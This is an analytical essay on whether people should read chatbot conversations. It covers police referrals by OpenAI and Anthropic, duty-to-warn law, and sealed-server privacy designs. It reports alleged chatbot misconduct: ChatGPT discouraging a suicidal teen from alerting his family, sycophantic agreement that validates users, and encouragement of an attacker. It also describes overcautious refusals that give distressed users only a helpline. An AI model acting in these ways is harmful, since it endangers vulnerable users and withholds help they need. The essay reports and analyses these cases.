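In a trial published in March 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned 981 people to talk to ChatGPT daily for four weeks about personal matters, impersonal matters, or whatever they liked. The personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than the open-ended ones did, but somewhat less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People who chose to use it more were lonelier and more dependent, although loneliness could have caused the heavier use. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better than not using one.

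Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day study conducted with OpenAI on 981 people, apparently the same trial. Daily conversations shifted people's preferences from talking to humans toward talking to an AI, but only when the conversations became personal. If the shift lasts, confiding in a chatbot could gradually replace confiding in people who can do more to help.

### When the reply is bad

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself that April, sued OpenAI. According to their complaint, he had confided his suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT for months. When he wrote about leaving a sign of his plan where his family might find it and stop him, they allege, ChatGPT urged him not to and offered their conversation as the place where someone would really see him. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

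If the complaint is accurate, the boy's candor harmed him. Had he typed only that he felt low, he would probably have received general advice. Because he told ChatGPT about the sign he meant to leave, it could argue against leaving it, the one step that might have alerted his parents. A flattering chatbot can likewise do more harm to a woman who explains why she distrusts her doctor than to one who asks about side effects, because it can agree with her reasons. People who feel relieved after confiding in a chatbot may also feel less urgency to tell anyone else.

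Warning people about flattery doesn't seem to protect them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people saw one of several banners, or none, above a chatbot that tended to agree with them. One banner said the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. The banners changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

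Purohit and Heuer interviewed people with experience of therapy, who considered chatbots useful for everyday worries and loneliness but inadequate for trauma or suicidal thoughts. Those are also the subjects people find hardest to raise with another person, so a bad reply may do the most harm to the users who benefit most from a listener that won't judge them.

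## Does human reading prevent harm?

When a chatbot gives a dangerous user a bad reply, a human reader may be the only other person who can step in. It is hard to tell how often this prevents harm. If a company reports someone to the police and nobody gets hurt, the report may have stopped an attack, or the person may never have planned one. Counting attacks doesn't settle the question either. Mother Jones (2026) noted in April that only a few people who used chatbots while planning violence had gone on to attack anyone, so a rise or fall in that number could easily be chance.

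### What OpenAI's referral count leaves out

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September, and said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company didn't say how many referrals led to arrests, how the total compared with earlier quarters or how many conversations the referrals came from. OpenAI also gave no figure for mistakes.

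OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His detention must have begun around June 20, so this referral can't be one of the 200 that OpenAI counted for the third quarter.

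If the farmer meant what he wrote, the order may have protected the boy. The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter because a remark about killing someone looks different if the chatbot raised the subject.

The other report concerns a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. It may be the case described in the OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents. A man had typed detailed plans to murder his ex-girlfriend, OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and the police arrested him. According to the AI-generated entry, this "plausibly prevented harm". A stronger claim would need evidence that he would have acted. Still, a woman has an obvious interest in someone reading her former partner's plans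 to murder her.

More data may come in early 2027, when OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report on the second half of 2026. It has promised a new edition every six months, with anonymized examples and "relevant data", but it hasn't committed to particular figures. To judge whether the reviewers are right, outsiders would need to know what the police found as well as how many cases were referred.

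Other companies have published less. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and mentions sharing intelligence with the authorities "where appropriate". Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have published a count of the users it reported for planning violence. Companies do count government requests, but these are a different measure because the police initiate them. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, or about 14 a quarter, so it now seems to contact the police far more often than they contact it in an emergency.

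### The arithmetic of rare threats

How many harmless people's conversations must a company's staff read to find one dangerous person? The real rates aren't public, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a billion people use chatbots and 100 of them are planning violence. A classifier catches 90 percent of the planners and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users. Reviewers read every flagged conversation and uphold the flag for 95 percent of the planners and 1 percent of the harmless people.

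| | Planning violence | Harmless | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | about 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by software | 90 | about 100,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| Kept by reviewers | about 86 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 13 |

A flag from the software multiplies the odds that a person is planning violence by 9,000, and a reviewer's confirmation multiplies them by only another 95. But if the company called the police about everyone the software flagged, officers would visit 100,000 harmless people. The reviewers reduce that number to 1,000, though they also dismiss four or five people who are planning violence.

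This is a good reason to have people check before anyone calls the police. It doesn't show that companies should call the police at all. A company that reported nobody would send no officers to harmless people's homes, though it would also leave all 100 planners alone. Checking also has a drawback, which is that strangers read what 100,000 harmless people wrote, or nearly 1,200 for each real planner the company reports.

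A further check, like OpenAI's second investigation, could help a great deal. If it kept 90 percent of the remaining real cases and 10 percent of the harmless ones, the police would hear about 77 planners and 100 harmless people. The company would miss another nine planners.

The assumption of 100 planners is a guess, but not an absurd one. *Judgments of predictability, preventability and causation of mental health homicides in England* gives a rate of 9.5 homicides per million people in England and Wales in the year to March 2024. At that rate, a population of a billion would have 9,500 a year. If one killer in a hundred discussed the plan with a chatbot, there would be about 95 to find. With the same software and equally skilled reviewers, the share of reports that were right would depend on the number of planners. It would be nearly half with 1,000 planners (about 855 real cases and 1,000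 false ones) and less than one in a hundred with ten.

The assumed skill of the reviewers is probably too high. They see only conversations that the software has already flagged, so most of the obviously harmless ones have been removed. Psychiatrists, who meet their patients, are wary of such predictions. In *Experiences and support needs of consultant psychiatrists following a patient-perpetrated homicide*, 72 of the 94 who answered the question did not think that predicting and preventing a homicide was the psychiatrist's responsibility. One said that risk assessments were not accurate enough "to predict such rare outcomes".

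The example also counts people, but software often scores messages. ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. Software that wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 would produce 250,000 false alarms a day, more than any review team could read with care. A company can raise the threshold for an alarm until its staff can keep up, but it will then miss more of the real planners.

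If OpenAI's process worked like the first example, its 200 referrals would have come from reading about 18,000 people's conversations, and about 16 of the people it reported would have been planning violence. The true figures could be much better or worse. OpenAI could easily publish how many people's conversations it read, and could estimate how many of the people it reported were planning violence by asking the police what happened.

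Reviewers can also err by dismissing a correct alarm. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that a woman suing OpenAI in California as Jane Doe says this happened with her stalker. She alleges that the company deactivated the man's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, but that a human safety team reviewed it the next day and overruled the software. The account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was targeting. The suit accuses OpenAI of letting him go on using ChatGPT and warning none of those people.

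### Three people whom Anthropic reported

A San Francisco user wrote in August 2026 that he had bought an AR-15 and said he had Dario Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic told the police that he intended to kill its employees, but he told a reporter he had been joking. Boguslaw, an investigative reporter who wrote about Anthropic's security operations for The American Prospect, notes that the company refused to show the police the messages, citing its internal policy.

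Boguslaw objects that Anthropic reported a man for what he typed and then withheld the evidence. There is a privacy argument for withholding it, because the rest of the conversation may not have concerned the police, and they could have sought a warrant. But withholding it weakens the usual case for human review. Companies have staff read the whole conversation because one line can mislead. If the police receive only the company's description, the officers deciding whether to knock on the door, and how heavily armed to be, know less than the reviewer did.

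The company had reasons for caution. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, days after the August messages, guards in Anthropic's lobby stopped a man who said that an executive would be killed. If a company ignored a threat and an employee was then killed, it could hardly defend itself by saying that the message had sounded like a joke.

The Florida woman's messages were more specific than a single outburst. She sent the first at 5:10 on a Saturday morning. Dellinger (2026) reports in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* that some 20 hours later she wrote "This is 100% last chance I'm done" and mentioned the new gun. On September 30, three days after that message, prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, a felony punishable by up to 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Constantin reports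 that the court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment for November 2. No one has proven that she intended to shoot anyone.

Her description of Claude as a diary could matter in court. *Felony or free speech* (McArthur, 2022) quotes the Florida law, which covers a threat sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". A threat in a private notebook would presumably not count, but a message to Claude might, because Anthropic employs people who may view it. The police learned of her words through human review, which may also be part of what made them a crime. Her lawyer could reply that she didn't expect a reader. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in such cases to show that a speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as threatening violence.

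The arrest is weak evidence that she was dangerous. McArthur found that authorities in the same county had used this law to arrest at least two dozen children since the start of 2020. A sheriff's office that arrests schoolchildren over threats was likely to arrest an adult who threatened the office itself.

A more recent referral ended without a charge. On November 24, 2026, a man in his forties in Namyangju, South Korea, disliked one of Claude's answers and wrote that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and ship explosives there as freight. *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (김, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave his message and user information to the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help. The police traced him through his internet address and went to his apartment on December 2, with a tactical unit standing by. He said he had lost his temper and sworn at the chatbot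 as a joke. The police found no explosives and closed the case, as New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) also reports.

The visit came eight days after the message, which is slow for an emergency, although the man was an ocean away from the building he had threatened. Anthropic's stated test for volunteering information to the authorities is an emergency involving imminent physical harm or death, according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026). It is hard to see how a threat made to a chatbot from an apartment near Seoul met that test, unless Anthropic staff believed a package might already be on its way.

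In two of the three cases, the company that judged the threat was also its target. Anthropic's reviewers may have been quicker to report threats against their colleagues than threats against strangers. OpenAI made no report in the Tumbler Ridge case, where the potential victims were strangers to the company, but a handful of cases from two companies can't establish a pattern. None of the three referrals is known to have stopped an attack or led to anyone's injury.

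A police visit can still lead to injury, especially for someone in crisis. The Washington Post, which tracked fatal police shootings in the United States from 2015 to 2024, found signs of mental illness in about one in five of the people killed. That figure doesn't measure the risk of any single visit, which is small. But most people police visit haven't been reported by a company as armed and threatening, and officers expecting a shooter may treat a frightened person as one. Companies could reduce the danger by telling the police how sure they are and whether the user seems to be in a mental health crisis.

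### *Tarasoff* and the laws that followed it

Therapists have faced the same choice for half a century, and American states changed the rules at different times, which allows a rough test of what reporting does. The rules grew out of the murder of Tatiana Tarasoff in 1969. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, had told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he intended to kill her, and Moore tried to have him detained. *Duty to Warn in the Emergency Department* recounts that the police decided Poddar was rational and let him go, and that Moore's superior ordered that nobody pursue the matter. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her on October 27.

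Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must use reasonable care to protect that person. Moore had told the police, although the case is often remembered as one about silence, and Ginsberg (2006) opens a law review article on it with a therapist who keeps his patient's secret. Moore's report failed to prevent the murder and, by most accounts, also ended the therapy, because Poddar never came back. Opponents of human review fear this outcome, in which a warning accomplishes nothing and the one professional talking to a dangerous person loses contact with him.

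By 2006, all but 13 states had passed statutes on the psychiatric duty to protect, some requiring warnings and others only permitting them (Soulier, Maislen and Beck, 2010, *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*). *The physician's unique role in preventing violence* explains that the duty, where it exists, usually applies only if the patient names a victim or has a history of violence, and that a therapist can generally meet it by telling the authorities, warning the victim or having the patient hospitalized. OpenAI's criteria are looser on one point, because the company may report a user who has not named a victim.

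Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, used the differences between states to estimate how mandatory laws affected homicide. He used a fixed-effects model, which in its simplest form is

H(s,t) = a(s) + b(t) + β × L(s,t) + e(s,t)

H is the homicide rate in state s in year t. The term a(s) accounts for permanent differences between states, such as Louisiana's high murder rate, and b(t) accounts for nationwide changes in each year. L is 1 when the state has a mandatory duty to warn and 0 when it doesn't, and e is the remaining error. The coefficient β is the estimated effect of the duty on the homicide rate. Suppose homicide fell by 1.0 per 100,000 people in states that did not change their laws, but by only 0.6 in a state that adopted a duty. Then β would be 0.4, meaning an estimated increase of 0.4 homicides per 100,000 people due to the law.

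Edwards's actual estimate was that size. He found that mandatory laws raised the homicide rate by 0.4, or 5 percent. He attributes the increase to some patients avoiding treatment that would have kept them from violence. If he is right, laws meant to protect potential victims led to more deaths than they prevented.

There are good reasons to doubt the number. A fixed-effects model can't remove the effect of something else that changed in some states around the time they passed their laws. Many passed them in the 1980s and early 1990s, when crack cocaine was driving up murder rates in some places sooner and more sharply than in others. Edwards ran falsification tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one, and reports that his result held up. But a January 2010 draft put the increase at 9 percent, according to Behar (2010), *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by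 9%, after Enactment*, a blog post that also calls such warnings malpractice.

The effect also looks too large for its supposed cause. In England and Wales, people with a mental disorder committed an estimated 11 percent of homicides from 2012 to 2022. If the American share was similar, homicides by this group would have had to rise by nearly half to increase the total by 5 percent. Therapists also see violent people who have no disorder, which makes the figure less implausible, but the laws would still have had to change the behavior of many people, most of whom had probably never heard of *Tarasoff*.

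Even if the estimate is right, the laws may have changed how therapists behaved rather than how patients did. In the 2010 draft, Edwards suggested that the laws gave therapists a reason to avoid the patients most at risk. *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (Edwards, 2013) likewise describes a direct effect on how professionals and patients deal with each other. A chatbot company can avoid a risky user by banning the account, which is much easier than it is for a therapist to turn away a patient. If avoidance drove the increase in homicide, the companies' bans are more worrying than their reading of conversations.

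These laws resemble referrals to the police more than human review as a whole. A therapist's patient always has a human listener, and the laws changed only what that listener had to do about a threat. Edwards also studied mandatory duties, whereas American chatbot companies now choose when to call the police. His result is therefore stronger evidence against requiring reports than against voluntary ones.

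### What teenagers would tell a doctor

Randomized trials avoid the problem that crack cocaine poses. In the best-known trial, published in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 1997, Carol Ford and colleagues had 562 students at three California high schools listen to a recording of a visit to a doctor. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one version, promised it with exceptions in another, and didn't mention it in a third.

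With either promise, 46.5 percent of the students said they were willing to disclose sensitive information about sex, drugs or their mental health, compared with 39 percent of those who heard no promise. The share who said they would seek care in future rose from 53 to 67 percent. After the complete promise, 72 percent said they would return to that doctor, compared with 62 percent after the limited promise, which had exceptions.

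Of the three promises, the limited one is closest to what an honest chatbot company could offer: privacy except when somebody seems to be in danger. The exceptions deterred about one in seven of the teenagers who would have returned after a promise of complete privacy. The laboratory experiments suggested a larger loss, between a third and a half of rare confessions. The difference may be because the students were answering questions about an imaginary visit. A girl who actually had to tell the doctor she was pregnant might react more strongly.

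### A break-even calculation

If honest notice of human review silences some dangerous people, review has to make up for the loss by stopping others. A simple calculation shows how much it would have to achieve. Consider only people who will hurt somebody unless something intervenes, and define three quantities:

- h is the chance that a candid conversation with the chatbot is enough to avert the harm.
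- d is the share of these people who stop confiding once they know that a person may read what they write.
- p is the added chance that review averts the harm, for someone who still confides.

Without review, everyone confides and the chance of averting harm is h. With review, only the share 1 − d confides, and each of those people has a chance of h + p. Review therefore prevents more harm than it causes if

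(1 − d)(h + p) > h

which rearranges to

p > h × d / (1 − d)

If h is 0.10 and d is 0.20, the threshold is 0.10 × 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.025. Review would have to stop more than 2.5 percent of the dangerous people who go on confiding, beyond those whom the chatbot would have calmed anyway. Other values give these thresholds for p:

| | d = 0.15 | d = 0.20 | d = 0.33 | d = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
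| h = 0.10 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| h = 0.30 | 0.053 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The lowest value of d is close to the loss in Ford's trial, and the two highest match the laboratory estimate for rare confessions.

In the earlier example, software and reviewers reported 85.5 percent of the real planners to the police. To reach a p of 0.025, the police would need to stop about 3 percent of those planners. If half of dangerous people fell silent, the police would need to stop about 12 percent. Officers can take away guns, and a visit alone may make someone reconsider, so 3 percent seems attainable. On these assumptions, review probably does more good than harm among truly dangerous people, unless chatbots are much better at talking them out of violence than anyone has shown.

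The formula depends on several assumptions that could be wrong. One is that people who fall silent get no help. Some might still describe their anger without mentioning a plan, and any help they got would lower the threshold. Another is that people who fall silent are no more dangerous than those who keep talking. If careful planners fall silent first, reviewers will mostly read messages from hotheads, and p will be smaller than in the example.

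And h could be negative. If a chatbot encourages an attacker, as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege ChatGPT did, people are safer when he doesn't confide in it, so review does more good than harm even if it stops nobody. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is now also giving ChatGPT the ability to end a chat when someone seems fixated on seriously hurting another person. Once the chat ends, the chatbot can neither calm the user nor encourage him, so h moves toward zero and there is less candor for human review to suppress.

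The largest omission is everyone who isn't planning violence. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 1.2 million people a week write to ChatGPT about suicidal plans or intent. If a prominent notice about human readers led 20 percent of them, or 240,000 people, to stop, and confiding would have saved one in 10,000 of those, 24 people would die. Among 100 people planning violence, with h at 0.10, d at 0.20 and a generous p of 0.10, 10 would be stopped without review and 16 with it. Each attack could kill several people, so the totals might be similar, but a small effect on the much larger group could outweigh the benefit of review in the smaller one.

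That comparison could go the other way. Nobody has measured whether confiding in a chatbot prevents suicides, and if Adam Raine's parents are right, it can contribute to one. A company could also limit the loss by telling users plainly that it doesn't report suicidal thoughts to the police, if that is its policy. Someone who fears a police visit might then keep typing, though someone ashamed to have anyone read their messages might not.

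Nobody has measured h for violence either, and the only estimates of d come from volunteers who risked little. The value p is the easiest to learn about. OpenAI already rates its serious cases against structured criteria, so it could compare users just above its threshold for referral with users just below it. Attacks are too rare for this comparison to show a difference in deaths, but the police could report how often they found a weapon, a target list or a person who needed a hospital. The argument for human readers would be much stronger if they found one of these in half of OpenAI's 200 cases than if they found one in 16 of them.

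## Can a service that its operator cannot read still be kept safe?

A company that cannot read its users' conversations has nothing to refer to the police. On May 13, 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, a chatbot mode for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* describes it as a space to explore ideas "without anyone watching". Meta says that even its own staff cannot see the messages, which disappear by default. Most companies design their safety measures on the assumption that somebody can look at a conversation if necessary, and some of those measures stop working when nobody can.

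### How a sealed server works

Ordinary encryption protects a message on its way to the company, but the message must then be decrypted for the model to process it. A computer can in theory calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, but Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, found that existing privacy techniques either made the answers worse or were too slow by a factor of thousands or more. They turned instead to a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of a server where the message is readable only while the model works on it. The hardware prevents the administrators of the rest of the machine from looking inside.

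The user's phone still has to tell a sealed server from an ordinary one that imitates it. It does this through remote attestation, in which the server's hardware proves what software it is running. Suppose the nurse who drinks before her shifts writes to Incognito Chat. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which the company revised in October 2026, sets out the steps:

1. Her phone obtains an anonymous credential, a token proving that it belongs to a genuine WhatsApp user without revealing which one. It contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which removes her internet address.
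2. When the server starts, its AMD processor computes a measurement, a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Any change to that software changes the fingerprint.
3. The phone sends a random number. The sealed area generates a fresh pair of keys, and the processor signs a report that covers the measurement, the new public key and the random number. AMD's certificates show that the signature comes from a real AMD chip.
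4. The phone checks the signature, and checks that the random number is the one it sent, so nobody can reuse an old report. It also checks that Cloudflare, a third company, has recorded the measurement in a log. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing.
5. The phone and the sealed area agree on a temporary key, which encrypts the nurse's message and the reply. Meta's other computers carry the encrypted text but never hold the key.

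The server keeps nothing after it answers a message, so the phone has to resend the earlier part of the conversation with each new one. This also means Meta has no transcript to hand over to a court.

### The main designs

Apple introduced the first large system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. Several companies have since built their own.

| Design | What it runs | What outsiders can check |
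|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac | Every production version of the software |
| WhatsApp's Private Processing | Message summaries, writing help, Incognito Chat | The software (approved researchers only), but not the models or their standing instructions |
| Google's Private AI Compute | AI features on devices such as Pixel phones | Published fingerprints of the software, and an outside audit |
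| Confer | A general chatbot | Its open-source code |

All of these systems try to deny insiders special access to user data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* rules out such access for its engineers, even during an outage, and Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) also rules it out in emergencies. The systems differ more in how much users have to take on trust. According to Apple's announcement, as quoted by 9to5Mac, an Apple device sends data only to servers that prove they are running publicly listed software. When Google launched its system in November 2025, it checked its servers against internal reference values and said it would let outside experts inspect the evidence later.

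Apple has since extended its system to Google's data centers, which use Nvidia and Intel chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component that could leak user data must be verified through at least two independent manufacturers, so compromising one supplier would not be enough to expose that data. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections during a preview in the summer of 2026.

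Apple, Meta and Google also try to stop an attacker from singling out one person. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early analysis by a security firm, noted that nobody had applied this idea to machine learning before. If an insider broke into one server, the relay and the anonymous credentials should prevent him from steering the nurse's messages to it. These same measures also prevent a safety team from following a dangerous user from one conversation to the next.

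Confer, Moxie Marlinspike's chatbot, also runs its model in a trusted execution environment. In 2026 Marlinspike announced that he would build Confer's technology into Meta AI. Muffett, in *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta*, predicted a "safety regulatory meltdown".

Running a model on one's own laptop offers more privacy than any of these, because the text never leaves the machine. According to Blockworks' *Your chatbot keeps receipts*, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, reports that these models can do only basic tasks, such as summarizing a PDF. They keep improving, but a laptop will probably always run a smaller model than a data center can.

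OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly published plans. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs wrote a design study on how a provider could run a model in sealed hardware, which would protect the model from thieves and the user from the provider. In November 2025 Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, wrote that the company's long-term plans included encrypting ChatGPT messages so that even OpenAI could not read them. In *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption*, Barczentewicz connects that post to OpenAI's fight with The New York Times over users' chats. In *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, Christakis and Swire (2026) left open whether either company would follow Meta. Both companies could evidently still read ordinary conversations in the second half of 2026, since both were reporting users to the police.

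### What the user must still trust

The nurse no longer has to trust Meta's employees not to look, but she does have to trust the chip makers and the people who wrote the software. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems that the firm found before Meta launched the system, eight of them serious. In one, the server loaded some settings after it had taken its measurement. A malicious employee could have used those settings to start a program that copied every message elsewhere, and the nurse's phone would not have detected the change because the fingerprint would have stayed the same. In another, the server's report contained no random number from the phone, so an attacker who broke into one sealed server once could have replayed its report from a fake server indefinitely.

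Meta fixed both. It resolved 16 of the problems fully and four partly before the launch, and left eight minor ones unresolved. Trail of Bits concluded that sealed servers can work, though it expects other companies to make the same mistakes.

Better software can't prevent every attack. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server places a device costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory. The researchers recovered secret keys this way, including, in some cases, the keys that sign attestation reports. With those keys, an ordinary computer could pass for a sealed one. Meta logs which processors belong to its system, so an outsider could not simply use a key from another machine, but Meta has physical access to its own processors. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2025), concluded that the technology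 is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted, active attack. Meta acknowledges that data passing between some of its Nvidia chips is unencrypted, and it does not try to defend against collusion with its hardware suppliers.

TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* reports that the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the log in May 2026 and found 30 still at their first entry and the other ten not set up. That raises doubts about whether outsiders could check the system at the time, but it isn't evidence that Meta could read the chats.

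Some information leaves the sealed area by design. When the model needs current information, it sends a readable search query to Meta, which passes it to a search engine. Each query can have up to 100 characters, and one message can produce up to five queries. If the nurse asks where she could get help near Millfield, a query might include both the town's name and the word "alcohol". Meta does not attach her identity to the query, and she can turn searches off.

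For most users these weaknesses matter less than they may seem to. An authorized OpenAI employee can open a flagged conversation as part of the job, while a WhatsApp employee would have to attack the company's own equipment. That difference matters a lot for the nurse, but it may not be enough for a dissident whose government can pressure the company.

### Which safety measures still work

Such a service can still refuse requests, because the model produces the refusals itself, and it can still offer crisis lines. Christakis and Swire explain that Meta also runs classifiers inside the sealed area, which check both the user's messages and the model's answers and can block a reply. Meta says it can't infer a classifier's result from the amount of data traveling to and from it. Users who keep trying to get around the safeguards face a temporary block. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told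 reporters that the chatbot would steer users toward help, then refuse, and "eventually even just stop interacting" with them, Good Morning America reports.

A classifier can recognize a threat just as well in a sealed area, but it can use only the current conversation. If a man tells ChatGPT that he sees no reason to go on living, it can keep a note of this and use it when he asks for help with his will a week later. Incognito Chat would treat the request about the will as ordinary. A company could store such notes on the user's phone instead, but he could delete them.

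Alerts that a user has agreed to could work similarly. If the classifier detected an acute danger, it could include a hidden signal in its encrypted reply, and the phone could then text a friend the user had chosen in advance. No employee would see anything, so none could stop a false alarm. A user can already bring in a human reader by reporting a conversation, which sends it to Meta.

Bans are harder because Meta can't learn from a sealed chat that an account deserves one. Meta issues the anonymous credentials, so it can withhold them from an account it has banned for some other reason. Cryptographers have designed credentials that let a service lock out whoever sent an abusive request without learning who it was. To use them with sealed chats, a company would have to let one fact out of the sealed area, namely that the holder of a certain token had broken the rules.

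Linking accounts is close to impossible, because the relay and the credentials are designed to prevent it. The spam network that Anthropic found with Clio would have gone unnoticed on such a service, since none of its conversations broke a rule on its own. Each credential works only a limited number of times, which at least makes a large automated network more expensive to run.

Investigators lose the most. A BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline describes the concern that disappearing messages would make it impossible to establish whether a chat had led to someone's death. Adam Raine's parents built their case against OpenAI on his messages with ChatGPT. But the disappearing messages in the BBC report would vanish because Meta chose not to keep them, and sealing a server doesn't require that. A company with sealed servers could still leave a readable history on the user's phone, where a parent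 or the police with a warrant might find it.

Christakis and Swire point out that the police have other sources, including location records, facial recognition and cloud backups. These help once the police have a suspect, but they are less useful for finding a person nobody suspects, whereas a referral can identify such a person.

Companies have their own reasons to prefer services they cannot read. Many of the lawsuits against OpenAI depend on what it knew, and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could not have accused its employees of ignoring a threat if those employees had been unable to read it. Christakis and Swire suggest that accountability would have to move to the design stage, when a company trains its model and sets its classifiers' thresholds. A court could still ask whether the company had tested them properly, but not why a manager overruled his staff about a conversation.

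### Errors that nobody can see

A sealed classifier is difficult to test without real conversations to examine, and missed threats are harder to find than false alarms. If the classifier mistakes a Dungeons & Dragons player for a killer, the player can complain and submit the conversation, but a killer it mistakes for a novelist won't report the error. A company that relies on user reports will therefore hardly ever learn about missed threats. When it corrects the false alarms that users report, it may make the classifier more permissive without learning that more threats are getting through.

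Cathcart said that Meta's chatbot would err on the side of caution and refuse requests that somebody could interpret as harmful. A company that can't check the context later has good reason to do this, but the people it refuses may include the users whom privacy was supposed to help. For example, a woman who finally asks how dangerous her overdose was needs an answer, but the chatbot might give her only a helpline number.

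New kinds of harm are also harder to discover. Google's system releases anonymous statistics, using differential privacy to limit what they reveal about any one person. From these, Google could learn that many people had begun asking about a new drug, but not that its chatbot was feeding a few users' delusions. Companies can supplement the statistics with paid testers, invented conversations and volunteers. They can also study chats on an ordinary service, which they can still read, and fix the faults they find in both services. This works only if people behave similarly on both, which is doubtful when one is advertised as private.

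### A sealed classifier that can call for a person

Some of these losses would shrink if the classifier could send the worst cases to reviewers. Stuckey's post describes a system in which OpenAI would encrypt the messages and build automated systems to look for danger, and a small team of reviewers might see only the most serious cases, such as threats to someone's life.

Supporters of this compromise can argue that it protects everyone the software doesn't flag far better than a company's promise does. Staff could not browse those conversations, hackers could not steal them and courts could not obtain them. Attestation could let outsiders confirm that the sealed area has only one exit. But the compromise would not by itself reduce the number of harmless people whose conversations reach a reviewer, because the same classifier would raise the same false alarms.

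In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare pictures with the digital fingerprints of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. After about 30 matches, an Apple employee would look at the pictures and could report the user. That October, 14 prominent security researchers, including the cryptographers Ronald Rivest and Whitfield Diffie, argued in a paper called *Bugs in Our Pockets* that scanning everyone's private files is bulk surveillance even if it happens on the owner's phone. They warned that a government could order a company to search for something else, such as political material, and that users could not find out what was on the list. They also expected criminals to evade the scanner and malicious people to make it flag innocent users. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

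Two British intelligence officials, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, replied to such criticism in July 2022. They found no reason why companies could not scan devices safely in many situations with the right checks. For example, child protection groups in several countries could jointly verify the list of fingerprints, so that no single government could secretly add a picture of a protest. In his answer that October, Ross Anderson, one of the 14 researchers, especially doubted software that looks for grooming in text, because it would raise too many false alarms.

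Part of the 2021 case applies poorly to chatbots. The classifier runs on the company's sealed server rather than on a phone the user owns, so people trying to evade it can't take it apart on their own devices. The company's own product is also one side of the conversation.

The objection about expansion applies here almost completely, but Levy and Robinson's remedy does not. Several organizations can agree on whether a known picture shows child abuse, but there is no list of known threats for them to verify. A classifier's judgments depend on its training. Meta lets approved researchers inspect its software but keeps its models and their instructions private, publishing only fingerprints of them. If a company with an exit for dangerous conversations worked the same way, outsiders could see that it had changed its classifier, but not whether the new one was better at recognizing suicidal users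 or also flagged strike organizers. A credible exit would need a classifier that independent groups could test with their own examples before each update.

### Whether the exit brings back the watcher

Even if everyone could verify the exit, a company would have to tell users about it. The notice might say that nobody can read a conversation unless software concludes that the user is about to hurt someone. Users who read the notice would know that a person might read their conversations.

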